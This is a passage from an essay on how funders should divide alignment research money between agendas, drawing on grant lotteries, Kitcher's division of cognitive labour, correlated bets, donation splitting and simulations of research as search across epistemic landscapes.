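A draw among all applicants makes no use of what reviewers know, and even poor reviewers know something useful. Haining Wang's results imply a correlation of roughly 0.13 between average scores and citations among rejected papers. Suppose a funder of alignment research can pay for one application in ten, and the value of projects varies as widely as physicists' citations did in the 2016 data. The table compares the average value of a grant under three rules, with the average from a draw among all applicants set to 1. The partial lottery funds the top 5% of applications outright and picks the other half of the winners at random from the next 10%.

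| Correlation between score and log value | Draw among everyone | Partial lottery | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.21 | 2.27 |

A full lottery loses about a fifth of the value of strict ranking when reviewers are weak, and more than half when they are good. A partial lottery loses less than 3% in either case. A funder could easily recover that loss by asking for shorter proposals or holding fewer meetings, particularly in a field where the same people write the proposals, review them and do the research.

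A lottery makes sense when reviewers are unsure, and funders can ask them how confident they are. In TASTE, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, but these were only 65 of 353 comparisons. If two reviewers are confident that a proposal is much better than its rival, a funder should follow their judgement, at least when both proposals belong to the same kind of research. If neither reviewer has a clear preference, the funder can save time by choosing at random.

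Drawing lots would also let funders test whether alignment grants make a difference. Winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck, so comparing them would be cleaner than comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, though funders would still have to pool several rounds. Losing a draw might be less discouraging than being rejected on merit. Applicants to a New Zealand scheme that uses a ballot favoured the ballot by about two to one, and scientists in another survey accepted randomisation if peer review came first.

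A lottery doesn't spread effort across agendas, however. Avin (2019) argues, partly from simulations of research as a search across a landscape, that randomness protects unconventional work from reviewers who dislike it. But a lottery can only protect proposals that somebody has written. Agent foundations made up 1.7% of the conference papers in Silva's count. If its share of applications were the same, ten grants drawn at random would have about a 16% chance of including any agent foundations project. A funder who wants variety could hold a separate draw for each agenda, but would first have to decide how many grants each one gets.

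## Dividing researchers between competing approaches

Deciding how many grants each agenda gets is a case of what philosophers of science call the division of cognitive labour, the problem of how a community should divide its researchers between approaches to the same question when nobody knows which will work.

### Kitcher's problem

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess at the structure and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays, and the structure remains unknown. The story is based on the search for the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick found partly by building models.

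Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have had a better chance if some of them had built models. Kitcher gives a real example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move seemed hopeless, because geophysicists had apparently shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

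A chemist doesn't have to be stubborn to work on the less promising method. Someone who believes that X-rays are more likely to work can still choose to build models, because plenty of colleagues are already using X-rays. But this makes sense only for a chemist who cares whether the community finds the answer. One who cares only about personally using the right method should use X-rays.

### How to split 100 chemists

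Suppose X-rays have a 50% chance of revealing the structure if enough people use them, model-building has a 20% chance, and the two can't both succeed. If n people use a method, they realise a share 1 − exp(−n/20) of its full chance. Twenty people realise 63% of it and sixty realise 95%. With N chemists in total, n of them on X-rays, the chance of finding the structure is

0.5 × (1 − exp(−n/20)) + 0.2 × (1 − exp(−(N − n)/20))

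The best split depends on how much one more person would add to each method. The first chemist on X-rays adds 2.4 percentage points, the eighteenth adds 1.04 and the twentieth adds 0.94, while the first model-builder adds 0.98. A community of up to 18 should therefore all use X-rays. A nineteenth person would add about as much to either method, and a twentieth should build models.

In a larger community, the split is best when one more person would add the same amount to either method. This happens when

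n = N/2 + 10 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ N/2 + 9.2

With 100 chemists, about 59 should use X-rays and 41 should build models. This split gives them a 65% chance of success, compared with 50% if they all use X-rays.

The community wants only the highest chance of success, and it divides because returns diminish, not because it dislikes risk. If everyone used X-rays, the hundredth person would add only 0.02 points, while the first model-builder would add almost a full point. If every extra person added as much as the one before, everyone should use X-rays, however large the community was.

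### Approaches that need a critical mass

Returns don't always diminish from the start. A few people working on a new agenda may achieve little until there are enough of them to build shared tools and check each other's work. Kitcher also considers this case, with a formula in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If a method needs M people to reach its full chance, n people realise this share of it:

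3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³

Suppose both methods need 100 people. The 59–41 split now leaves both groups too small and gives only a 39% chance of success, while putting everyone on X-rays still gives 50%. If each method needs only 25 people, the same split gives both their full chance of success, for a total of 70%.

A funder therefore has to know roughly how many people an agenda needs before spreading money more widely. Arb Research counts at most ten people on each theoretical alignment agenda. If that many people can make progress on an agenda, a few more grants could be very valuable. If the agenda needs fifty, adding two researchers would probably achieve little, and the funder should either fund enough researchers or none.

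### Competition for credit

Selfishness can produce a reasonable split even though nobody assigns chemists to methods. Kitcher imagines a second community whose members care only about winning a prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crowding makes a method less attractive.

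In the example with 100 chemists and diminishing returns, people stop switching when 79 use X-rays and 21 build models. Each then has about a 0.62% chance of the prize, and the community has a 62% chance of finding the structure. Competition achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement but leaves too many chemists on X-rays, because a newcomer to that method gains a chance of the prize mostly by reducing colleagues' chances and has no reason to take that into account.

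Competition works less well when approaches need a critical mass. Suppose each method needs 25 people and all 100 chemists start on X-rays. Each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, but anyone who switched alone to model-building would have less than 0.1%. Nobody moves, even though a split would raise the community's chance from 50% to 70%. But if seven people switch together, their odds improve, and others have a reason to follow until about 28 people are building models. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can be useful because they can move a whole group at once. A funder could do the same by paying for a team of seven instead of seven separate people.

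Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asks why scientists follow the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. One alternative would be to reward people for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the example, this would produce the ideal 59–41 split because the two methods can't both succeed. But often two projects can both succeed, and the second success adds little once the answer is known. Strevens argues that the priority rule suits this situation because it gives no credit for the second success and so draws more people to the project that is more likely to succeed.

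If X-rays and model-building succeeded or failed independently, for example, the best split would be 64–36. But a 59–41 split would lower the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point. The example gives much stronger support to dividing the community than to any particular way of awarding credit.

Real competition also differs from these models in how credit is divided. Stein (2021), working with Ryan Hill, found that in races between teams of structural biologists, the losers received only 20% fewer citations than the winners. If runners-up get most of the credit, people have less reason to leave a crowded approach. In the extreme case, if everyone who used the successful method got full credit, all 100 chemists would go back to X-rays.

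Credit also depends on who hears about a discovery. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated a network of 100 scientists in which news of a discovery spreads from person to person. Members of a long-established group and a newer group were equally able, but the established group had more connections. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the established scientist got the credit 42% of the time and the newcomer 17%, with the rest ending in ties. When new scientists then chose projects partly by where people like them had recently received credit, the community quickly moved away from the ideal split it had started with.

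In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) add the option of continuing ordinary work instead of competing. In one of their examples, three linguists could try to decode an ancient text. Once a famous scholar and a mid-career colleague have entered, an early-career researcher would expect to lose by joining, because a small chance of the prize isn't worth the effort of starting. Bergstrom and colleagues also find that letting people publish partial results can delay the full solution. Some may take credit for the easy stages and leave, when they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had counted.

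This is close to Wentworth's worry about alignment, where visible results on easier problems keep people employed. Alignment has no single prize for a solution, and an interpretability researcher can earn credit for each paper even if the agenda never makes an AI system safe. Competition therefore probably does less to reduce crowding in alignment than in the chemists' race.

The priority rule, which rewards researchers for being first, may also do harm. In a simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science*, it led researchers to run smaller and less reliable studies. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence of the rule relies on findings being replicable. Unreliable findings matter more in alignment than in most sciences, because a hasty and mistaken claim that a method works could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

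### When nobody knows the odds

In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) object to Kitcher and Strevens's shared assumptions that all scientists know what everyone else is working on and how each project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it.

To test the first assumption, Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 simulated scientists on a map where distance represented difficulty of communication. The scientists chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which was harder and needed more people. When all the scientists could see one another, most chose the harder project, which was the right division for a group that size. When they could see only half as far, a majority chose the easier project, and when they could see less than about a third as far, nobody worked on the harder one. They couldn't see how crowded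 the easier project was, so they overestimated how much they would add to it.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because its scientists act as if colleagues they can't see don't exist. A real researcher whose ten nearest colleagues all work on interpretability would guess that many others do too. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that people mostly know colleagues with similar interests and rarely know the size of their field, so the guess could be badly wrong. Surveys like Arb Research's help researchers guess better, even if their headcounts are rough.

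Relaxing the second assumption had a smaller effect. When the 500 scientists held different beliefs about the difficulty of the projects, but were right on average, between 1% and 12% of them ended up on the wrong project. But beliefs about alignment agendas may not be right on average. Muldoon and Weisberg also point out that a project's "chance of success" is a bet. Chemistry based on phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, had no chance of being right, though eighteenth-century chemists couldn't have known that.

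The example with 100 chemists shows how much such mistakes matter. In the last column of the table, the chemists have the two chances backwards, so model-building actually has the 50% chance and X-rays have the 20% chance.

| Chemists on X-rays and on models | Chance of success if the estimates are right | If they are the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 (everyone on the likelier method) | 50% | 20% |
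| 79 and 21 (competition for a prize) | 62% | 52% |
| 71 and 29 (in proportion to the estimated chances) | 64% | 58% |
| 59 and 41 (best split if the estimates are right) | 65% | 63% |
| 50 and 50 | 64% | 64% |

With this many people, the exact split hardly matters as long as neither method is neglected. If the estimates are right, an equal split does about half a percentage point worse than the best split, and its result is the same if the estimates are backwards. So the models are more useful than Muldoon and Weisberg's criticism might suggest, because a funder can use them without knowing the odds precisely. The models don't explain how real scientists divide themselves well, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists usually do. But they agree that it is often right for scientists to spread their effort across approaches.

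A more basic limit is that the list of approaches has to be known from the start. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, turns instead to landscape models, in which scientists discover the approaches as they search.

### Correlated bets

Splitting people between two methods helps only if one might work when the other fails. Suppose a funder backs ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success, and needs only one to work. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

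Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about future AI systems, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance of success overall, so it must have a 20% chance when the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45%. That is lower than the chance with six independent projects, and adding more projects that rely on the same assumption could never raise it above 50%.

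| Ten projects, each with a 10% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All independent | 65% |
| All rely on one assumption | 45% |
| Five rely on one assumption and five on an unrelated one | 56% |
| Five rely on an assumption and five on its opposite | 67% |

Anyone assessing the projects one at a time will miss this difference, because each has the same 10% chance in every row. The last row does best because one group of projects is always working under a true assumption. This can justify funding projects that look considerably worse. If ten projects shared an assumption and a funder replaced five of them with projects that rely on its opposite, the new ones would need only a 2.5% chance each to keep the overall chance of success at 45%.

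These figures apply only if one success is enough. If alignment needs several things to work at once, shared assumptions can help. For example, if a safe system requires both good oversight and good interpretability, and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting both is 25% if they are independent but 50% if they succeed or fail together. If each success lowers the risk a bit more, correlation doesn't change the average reduction, but it makes a very bad outcome more likely. The case for variety is strongest if a single sound agenda could solve most of the problem.

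### Covering different assumptions

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna applied this reasoning to alignment before most of today's agendas existed. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), she argues that research teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows how advanced AI systems will be designed. Some of the work will turn out to be useless, but a portfolio makes it more likely that at least one team's assumptions are right.

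Krakovna's main example is the assumption that future systems will resemble current ones. People who believe this tend to run experiments on current systems, while people who doubt it tend to do theory or look for safer designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to write down what a system should value or have it learn this from people, and about whether a unified system is easier to make safe than one built from separately trained parts. Krakovna lists combinations that few people were studying, including modular systems and less popular learning algorithms.

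By this standard, a line of research can be worth funding even if most experts doubt it. Krakovna calls MIRI's work controversial but considers it quite useful because it "relies on a unique combination of assumptions that other groups are not exploring". The calculation with five replaced projects supports her view, provided that MIRI's chances weren't negligible. But she doesn't estimate those chances, and a funder can't work out how much to spend on each assumption just from a list of reasonable ones.

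Krakovna's examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and they don't include the language models that now dominate the field. Someone who had spread money evenly over her list would still have missed something important. She warned about unknown unknowns, and suggested encouraging researchers from different backgrounds and possibly drawing lots among good proposals.

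In 2026, as money for AI safety grew quickly, some people called for uncorrelated bets in a much broader sense. They argue that once money is plentiful, missing good projects that don't fit a funder's usual way of judging becomes a bigger danger than funding bad ones. They want funders to back people who understand the problem differently, such as those who would train AI systems to care about people rather than to obey constraints, or who would strengthen democratic institutions so that voters can control how companies use AI.

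Grantmakers who think alike will probably make the same mistakes, so shared blind spots are a reasonable worry. But an unfamiliar idea may still rely on the same assumptions as familiar ones. AE Studio's search for neglected approaches, for example, led it back to interpretability. Independence also helps little if each project is very unlikely to succeed, since ten independent projects with a 0.1% chance each have only about a 1% chance of producing even one success. Funders should ask applicants which common assumption their project doesn't rely on, and why it could still work if that assumption is false.

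### Why a small donor should back one option

Small donors should usually not divide their own donations, though many people take the case for variety to mean that they should. *Dialogue on Donation Splitting* sets out the standard argument for someone who gives less than $100,000 and wants to do as much good as possible. If one charity can do the most good with the first dollar, it should get the next dollar too, unless the donation is large enough to change which charity is best. For example, if the best charity has a programme that needs another $50,000, someone with $20,000 should give it everything, while someone with $80,000 should give it $50,000 and then check whether another charity would make better use of the rest.

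This is compatible with the 59–41 split. Suppose 79 chemists use X-rays, 21 build models, and a donor can pay for one more. An extra X-ray chemist would add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, while an extra model-builder would add 0.34, about seven times as much. The donor should therefore pay for a model-builder rather than half of each. Forty donors in a row could make the same choice before X-rays became the better option. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* similarly argues that the world's charities should be diverse, but that a donor can contribute to this diversity by giving everything to the most underfunded one.

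Donors may still want to spread their money to be sure of having achieved something, but wanting that certainty can lead them to do less good. Suppose a coin toss decides whether 100 people will be safe without any donation (heads) or none will (tails). Charity A would protect 100 more people either way, leaving 200 safe after heads and 100 after tails. Charity B would protect 10 more after heads and 210 more after tails, leaving 110 safe after heads and 210 after tails. Each charity gives an even chance of a higher or a lower total, and both of B's totals are ten higher than A's. But a donor who wants to be certain of making a large difference will choose A, because B might protect only 10 more people.

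The argument has exceptions that matter in alignment. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that a very large donation, or one to a very small charity, can run into diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving is large enough that it must consider the whole portfolio. Many agendas are so small that even one salary is a big change, so a donor who can pay for three researchers may have good reason to fund more than one agenda. If many donors fill the same gap at once, they will give too much, but they can avoid this by telling each other what they plan to fund.

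### Researchers' own judgement

Another objection is that researchers should work on whatever they think is best, without worrying about how effort is divided overall. They know their own skills and often know more about a problem than any funder. Changing direction also sets them back. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* argues that because scientists always lose something when they switch methods, the best time to influence the division of labor is during training and recruitment.

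People who follow their own judgement can also produce variety without intending to. If 20 of the 100 chemists believed that model-building was the better method, and everyone used the method they thought better, the community would have a 62% chance of success, the same as with competition for a prize. This requires people to disagree and to act on their own views. In the *TASTE* study, safety researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than chance, so they disagree often. But someone who prefers agent foundations may still take a job in interpretability because it has more jobs.

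*Division of cognitive labour in accordance with researchers' ability*, a 2014 essay, argues that the most talented scientists should concentrate on producing new ideas and leave others to prove them or make them precise. The essay concedes that people are poor at recognising talent, which makes the plan hard to carry out. A funder can act on the sounder part of the idea by deciding roughly how much each agenda needs and then letting researchers choose their own problems.

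How much a researcher should weigh personal fit depends on how uneven the current split is. If 59 chemists are using X-rays and 41 are building models, another person of average skill would add about the same to either method, so a newcomer should choose whichever they are better at. If the split is 79 to 21, a newcomer would have to be about seven times as productive with X-rays as with models to justify choosing X-rays.

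## Searching when the good directions are unknown

Kitcher's chemists knew from the start that they had two methods to choose between. But researchers often find out what their options are, and how good each one is, only by working on them. A funder then has to decide how much to spend on exploration (work in unknown directions) and how much on exploitation (further work in directions already known to be good).

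### A map of possible projects

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models research as a search across a map, called an epistemic landscape. Each point is one approach to a topic, defined by its question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches lie close together, and a point's height is the value of what somebody using that approach would discover. In one example, on synthetic DNA, one group of chemists made new DNA bases, another built them into a strand, and a third used computers to study how stable they were. Each discovery gave other groups something to work on, unlike in a race for a single answer, which ends when one group succeeds.

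In the simulations, the map is a grid of 101 by 101 projects, most of them worthless except for those on two hills. Researchers start at random points on the worthless ground and can't see the whole map. Some are climbers, who ignore everyone else. They continue if their current project is better than their last one, and turn back and try another direction if it is worse. Followers prefer projects close to what others have already found, while mavericks avoid projects that others have tried. Groups of followers did worse than groups of climbers, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

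A climber's starting position decides which hill the climber reaches. Suppose there are twelve projects in a row, with these values:

1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 7, 4, 2

Each researcher moves to the better neighbouring project until neither neighbour is better. Anyone who starts on one of the first five projects ends up at the one worth 5, and everyone else at the one worth 10. The people stuck at 5 have made no mistake they could notice, since both neighbouring projects are worse.

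A researcher who starts at random has a 42% chance of missing the best project. If three researchers start at separate random points, the chance that all of them miss it is 7%. But if all three start on the same project, perhaps because they had the same mentor, the chance is still 42%.

### Corrections to the model

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports errors in the code for two of the three types of researcher, which make the original results unreliable. For example, climbers on flat ground were supposed to keep walking, but in the code they stood still 98% of the time. Groups of ten did better if they walked in straight lines or wandered at random.

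| How the ten researchers searched | Groups that found both peaks | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, as coded in 2009 | 95% | 6,075 |
| Walking in straight lines | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Wandering at random until they reached a hill, then climbing it | 98.9% | 249 |

The comparison favours the wanderers, who could see the way up once they reached a hill, while the climbers had to find it by trial and error. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this advantage explains a 24-fold gap. Even the wanderers sometimes failed, and in 56 of 5,000 groups all ten people ended up on the same hill.

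Alexander and colleagues find no reason in the model to think a community needs a mixture of research styles. On more rugged maps, where neighbouring projects can differ greatly in value, they find that learning from others helps only in particular circumstances, which researchers may have no way of recognising. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, similarly finds that variety helps only when the problem is difficult enough.

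*Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma 2013) makes a better case for mixing styles. Weisberg and Muldoon's followers often repeated others' work, which added nothing. Thoma replaced them with "extractors", who work close to the best known result without repeating it, and replaced the mavericks with "explorers", who try to move away from everyone else. The results for groups of 40 depended on how far researchers could see and move. If they could reach only neighbouring projects, groups of only explorers were fastest for most of the simulation. If they could reach projects three or more squares away, mixed groups did best. The table shows the share of the map's total value discovered by groups that could reach projects ten squares away.

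| Group | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All extractors | 25% | 64% | 85% |
| 40% explorers, 60% extractors | 42% | 77% | 93% |
| All explorers | 20% | 39% | 58% |

When researchers could see and reach the entire map, they did worse. The extractors all went to the highest known peak and abandoned the other hill. After 300 rounds, even the best mixed group had found 79% of the value, while mixed groups with a range of ten had found nearly all of it.

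In the successful mixed groups, explorers' discoveries were less valuable on average than extractors', even though the groups needed both. A researcher who cares only about personal results would therefore choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggests that extra credit for novelty might persuade some people to explore.

Extra credit may not be enough to sustain exploration. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulated 100 laboratories in which students of the most successful ones go on to found their own. If the rewards were large enough, laboratories that took risks could spread, because a few were so successful that they placed many students. But when students copied a mentor's taste for risk without being able to repeat the mentor's success, cautious laboratories tended to take over. A funder who wants exploration may have to keep paying for it instead of expecting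 successful explorers to train successors.

### When sharing results does harm

Thoma's extractors abandoned a good hill because they all reacted to the same discovery. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing evidence can have a similar effect. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews this result and the work that followed it.

In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between options whose success rates they don't know. Each uses the option that seems best, then learns from their own results and those of their contacts. A run of bad luck can make the better option look worse. If everyone hears about those results, they may all give up on that option, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the right answer.

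Zollman's main historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, so they settled on acid as the cause of ulcers. That consensus lasted until Warren and Marshall published their work on bacteria in 1983.

Sharing results can make individuals more accurate but also make the whole community more likely to abandon the better option. Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the new drug's rate. Five doctors each try it on ten patients and will abandon it if it cures fewer than half. If they don't share results, each has a 17% chance of abandoning the better drug, but the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 8,000, and any who continue can later correct the others. If they pool their results from all 50 patients, each doctor's chance of abandoning it falls to 6%, but the chance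 that all five abandon it rises to 6% because they all act on the same result.

This argument against sharing fails when the problem is easy. If the new drug cured 80% of patients, pooled results would mislead the doctors less than one time in a million, and keeping the doctors apart would only leave some of them wrong for longer. Rosenstock and colleagues, whose criticism Wu and O'Connor accept, add that limiting sharing helps mainly on difficult problems, where good data are scarce and withholding them does the most harm. A community with too little contact may also never agree. And if a single test can decide between two theories, there is little need to keep separate groups working on each.

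Experiments with people have given mixed results on whether groups do better with fewer connections between members. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, teams of six built technologies in stages. Teams whose members could see every innovation failed to reach the most advanced ones, and less connected teams were much more likely to succeed. But Mason and Watts found that groups with fewer connections generally did worse.

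Wu and O'Connor would rather let scientists share everything and have funders pay some of them to keep working on less promising options. But they think temporary separation can be useful. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project made images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so the similarity of the images was better evidence of their accuracy than it would have been if the teams had influenced each other.

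Paying some people to continue also makes more sense for alignment than restricting communication. Resolution's founders worry that groups exchange ideas too rarely, and they are probably right, given how little time is available. But if every group had dropped debate after Beth Barnes's discouraging experiments, nobody would be left to find out whether better rules could fix it.

### Avin's funding model

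Researchers in these models choose their own projects, but in practice somebody usually has to pay for them. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, adds a single funder to the map. The simulation works like this:

1. It begins with a map that has one hill for every 100 projects, with random positions and shapes. One researcher for every 200 projects starts at a random point.
2. Researchers spend two to seven years on a project and then add its value to the field's total. They are all equally skilled, so anyone who finishes a given project gets the same result.
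3. Researchers whose grants have ended apply to work on the best project next to their last one. Newcomers apply to work at random points.
4. The funder awards as many grants as have just ended, and about one applicant in five succeeds. Everyone else leaves the field.
5. A finished project's value drops to zero, because nobody needs to make the same discovery twice. If the project was worth at least 70% of the map's maximum, it also makes nearby projects less novel and so less valuable, and a new hill appears at a random place, representing a new line of research.

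Avin repeated this for 50 simulated years under five rules for choosing whom to fund:

- Perfect knowledge: the funder picks the most valuable projects anywhere on the map. No real funder could do this, but it gives a standard of comparison.
- Peer review: the funder picks the most valuable projects within two squares of past or present work and rejects everything else.
- Lottery: the funder picks at random.
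- Past funding: the original researchers keep their grants and nobody else gets one.
- Triage: the funder uses peer review for half of the grants and holds a lottery for the other half among projects that the reviewers can't see.

The limit of two squares has some empirical support. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores fell sharply when more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new, and Avin estimates that a project three squares from earlier work would be at least that unfamiliar. Under this limit, each researcher makes at most 21 projects visible, so with one researcher for every 200 projects, reviewers can judge at most about a tenth of the map at the start.

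An earlier version, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, compares a map of 2,500 projects with one of 250,000. On the small map, peer review and past funding both did slightly better than a lottery, which ignores useful information about past successes. Peer review did a little worse than past funding, possibly because it crowded researchers onto the same promising hill, where one person's discovery made everyone else's project less valuable. On the large map, the lottery did much better than both. New hills usually appeared far from earlier work, where only the lottery could fund projects.

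The large map also had fewer researchers per project than the small one. The number of researchers was the number of projects raised to the power of 3/4, which gives one researcher for every 7 projects on the small map and one for every 22 on the large one. Each researcher in this version makes only nine projects visible, so by a rough calculation, reviewers could judge about 72% of the small map at the start but only 33% of the large one. The lottery may therefore have won because reviewers could judge less of the map, not because the map was larger. However, the later version keeps the ratio of researchers to projects the same, and the choice of rule still had a clear effect on maps of 10,000 or more projects.

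Avin also varied how far reviewers could see on a map of 22,500 projects. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three squares, and triage still beat it at four or five. On large maps where discoveries changed the value of other projects in all the ways described in step 5, the lottery and triage did about as well as choosing projects with perfect knowledge. This is probably because the most valuable projects lie close together, so if they are all funded at once, one discovery can lower the value of the rest before they are finished.

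Each of these comparisons averages only five runs per rule, so small differences could be chance. The simulated peer reviewers judge familiar projects perfectly and can't judge unfamiliar ones at all. Real reviewers judge familiar projects much less accurately, which would favor the lottery, but they probably know something about unfamiliar ones, which would favor peer review.

### A lottery or equal shares

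A lottery does well in Avin's model partly because newcomers replace the people who lose and start at random points, bringing a steady supply of new ideas. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that most newcomers train in existing laboratories and start with similar projects. Avin also left out baseline funding, which gives every researcher a small, equal amount.

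Sakamoto put 20 researchers on a map of about 10,000 projects and gave them 50 units of money per round. The five who had done best in the previous round shared part of it. The rest of the money went either to five lottery winners or in equal shares to all 20. A newcomer replaced anyone who did no research for two rounds in a row. Newcomers from other fields started at random points, while those from the same field started on an existing researcher's project.

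When every newcomer came from another field, the funder did best to give 60% to 80% of the money to the top five, and it made little difference whether the rest was distributed by lottery or in equal shares. When every newcomer came from the same field, a lottery was useless, so a funder using one did best to give all the money to the top five instead. Equal shares still helped, and the best long-run plan with them was to give only 20% to 40% to the top five and divide the rest equally. If the funder chose the best proportion in each case, equal shares clearly beat a lottery when less than about 20% of newcomers came from other fields. Above that, the lottery was slightly better.

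Equal shares work because they keep people in unusual places long enough to find something. Suppose the top five get 40% of the money, and a researcher on poor ground never gets any of that 40%. Sakamoto's formula implies that this researcher lasts about 3 rounds on average under a lottery and about 25 with equal shares. When people leave under a lottery, their unusual projects end, and newcomers start beside somebody else.

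The model assumes that half as much money pays for half as much research, which is often false. Someone who needs a full-time job can't use a tenth of a salary to spend a tenth of the year on a difficult problem. Sakamoto accepts that equal shares would do badly if they were too small to support any research.

### Language models as researchers

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) simulates researchers using language models instead of simple rules. The models played researchers who chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed each other's submissions and applied for grants over ten simulated years. Researchers who ran out of money left. Explorers moved to distant topics, exploiters continued with familiar ones, and cautious explorers often moved to new topics close to what they knew. All three types began with equal money and reputation.

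| Strategy | Acceptance rate for papers | Chance of at least one highly cited paper | Still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 29.8% | 62% | 41% |
| Cautious explorers | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |

Cautious exploration gave the best balance, although exploiters had slightly more papers accepted and received slightly more funding. Cautious exploration also kept the community's topics varied. Jin and colleagues measured variety on a scale from 0, when everyone chooses the same topic, to 1, when choices are spread evenly. Communities of mostly cautious explorers scored 0.11 higher than communities of mostly exploiters. Communities of mostly explorers began with more variety but lost it as explorers ran out of money. Still, their average over the ten years was only about 0.02 lower than that of communities of mostly cautious explorers.

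The simulated researchers choose existing papers to submit as their own rather than discovering anything, and the reviewers see only titles, abstracts and topics. The results therefore show which strategy language models reward, which may differ from the one that finds the most valuable truths. Reviewers accepted 22% of the papers furthest from an author's earlier work and 48% of the closest, but the accepted papers in the furthest group received about twice as many citations. Reviewers might be undervaluing unfamiliar work, or they might be judging it more strictly and accepting only the best of it.

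The simulation is more useful as a warning about funding. Explorers were at first more likely than the others to stay active, and their disadvantage appeared only after several years of rejected papers and missed grants. A funder who checked on them early would have thought they were doing well.

### Does the map fit alignment?

Avin's results favour random choice when researchers are few compared with possible projects. In alignment, this depends on what counts as a project. Each point on the map in Avin's model stands for a project, and Avin thinks that even 10,000 may be too few for a broad topic. If alignment had 10,000 possible projects and 1,000 researchers, the ratio of one researcher to ten projects would fall between that of the small map, where past results did slightly better, and that of the large map, where the lottery did much better. If each agenda in Arb Research's survey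 were a point instead, researchers would greatly outnumber points, and a funder could judge nearly all the agendas from past results.

Far more alignment researchers work on interpretability than on theory, so reviewers can probably judge an unusual interpretability project by comparing it with similar ones. They have little to compare a new theory of agency with. Choosing at random therefore makes more sense for theory proposals, provided that somebody first removes the ones that couldn't work.

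Climbing and following also work only if nearby projects have similar value. Sakamoto defends this assumption by noting that innovative research often leads to a series of publications along similar lines, but this shows only that nearby projects are publishable. A map of how much projects reduce risk might have large flat areas, where every project relies on the same false assumption and small changes of direction wouldn't help. It might also have narrow peaks, if a small change in the rules of debate or in a training method decides whether the technique works on a very capable system. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Either would give a funder more reason to start people in widely separated places and less reason to expect them to improve their projects step by step.

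A more serious problem is that researchers in all the landscape models learn a project's true value when they finish it, which alignment researchers can't do. They have to go by visible success, and the projects that look most successful may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. More exploration can't fix this by itself, because researchers could reach a valuable project and leave it for one that looks better. A lottery doesn't fix it either, because its winners still choose their next project by what they can see.

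The highest point that anyone reaches may also be a better measure than the total value of all discoveries, if one sound agenda could solve most of the alignment problem. This would strengthen the case for exploration, but also for staying on a promising hill long enough to climb it. Researchers in Avin's 50-year simulation have time to do both, but alignment researchers may not.

The assumption of equal skill makes lotteries look better than they are. If all researchers are equally good, funding past winners can't direct money to better researchers, and no money is wasted on worse ones when funders choose at random. Real researchers differ in skill. Avin also warns that the results don't apply to funders who choose people instead of projects, as alignment fellowships do.

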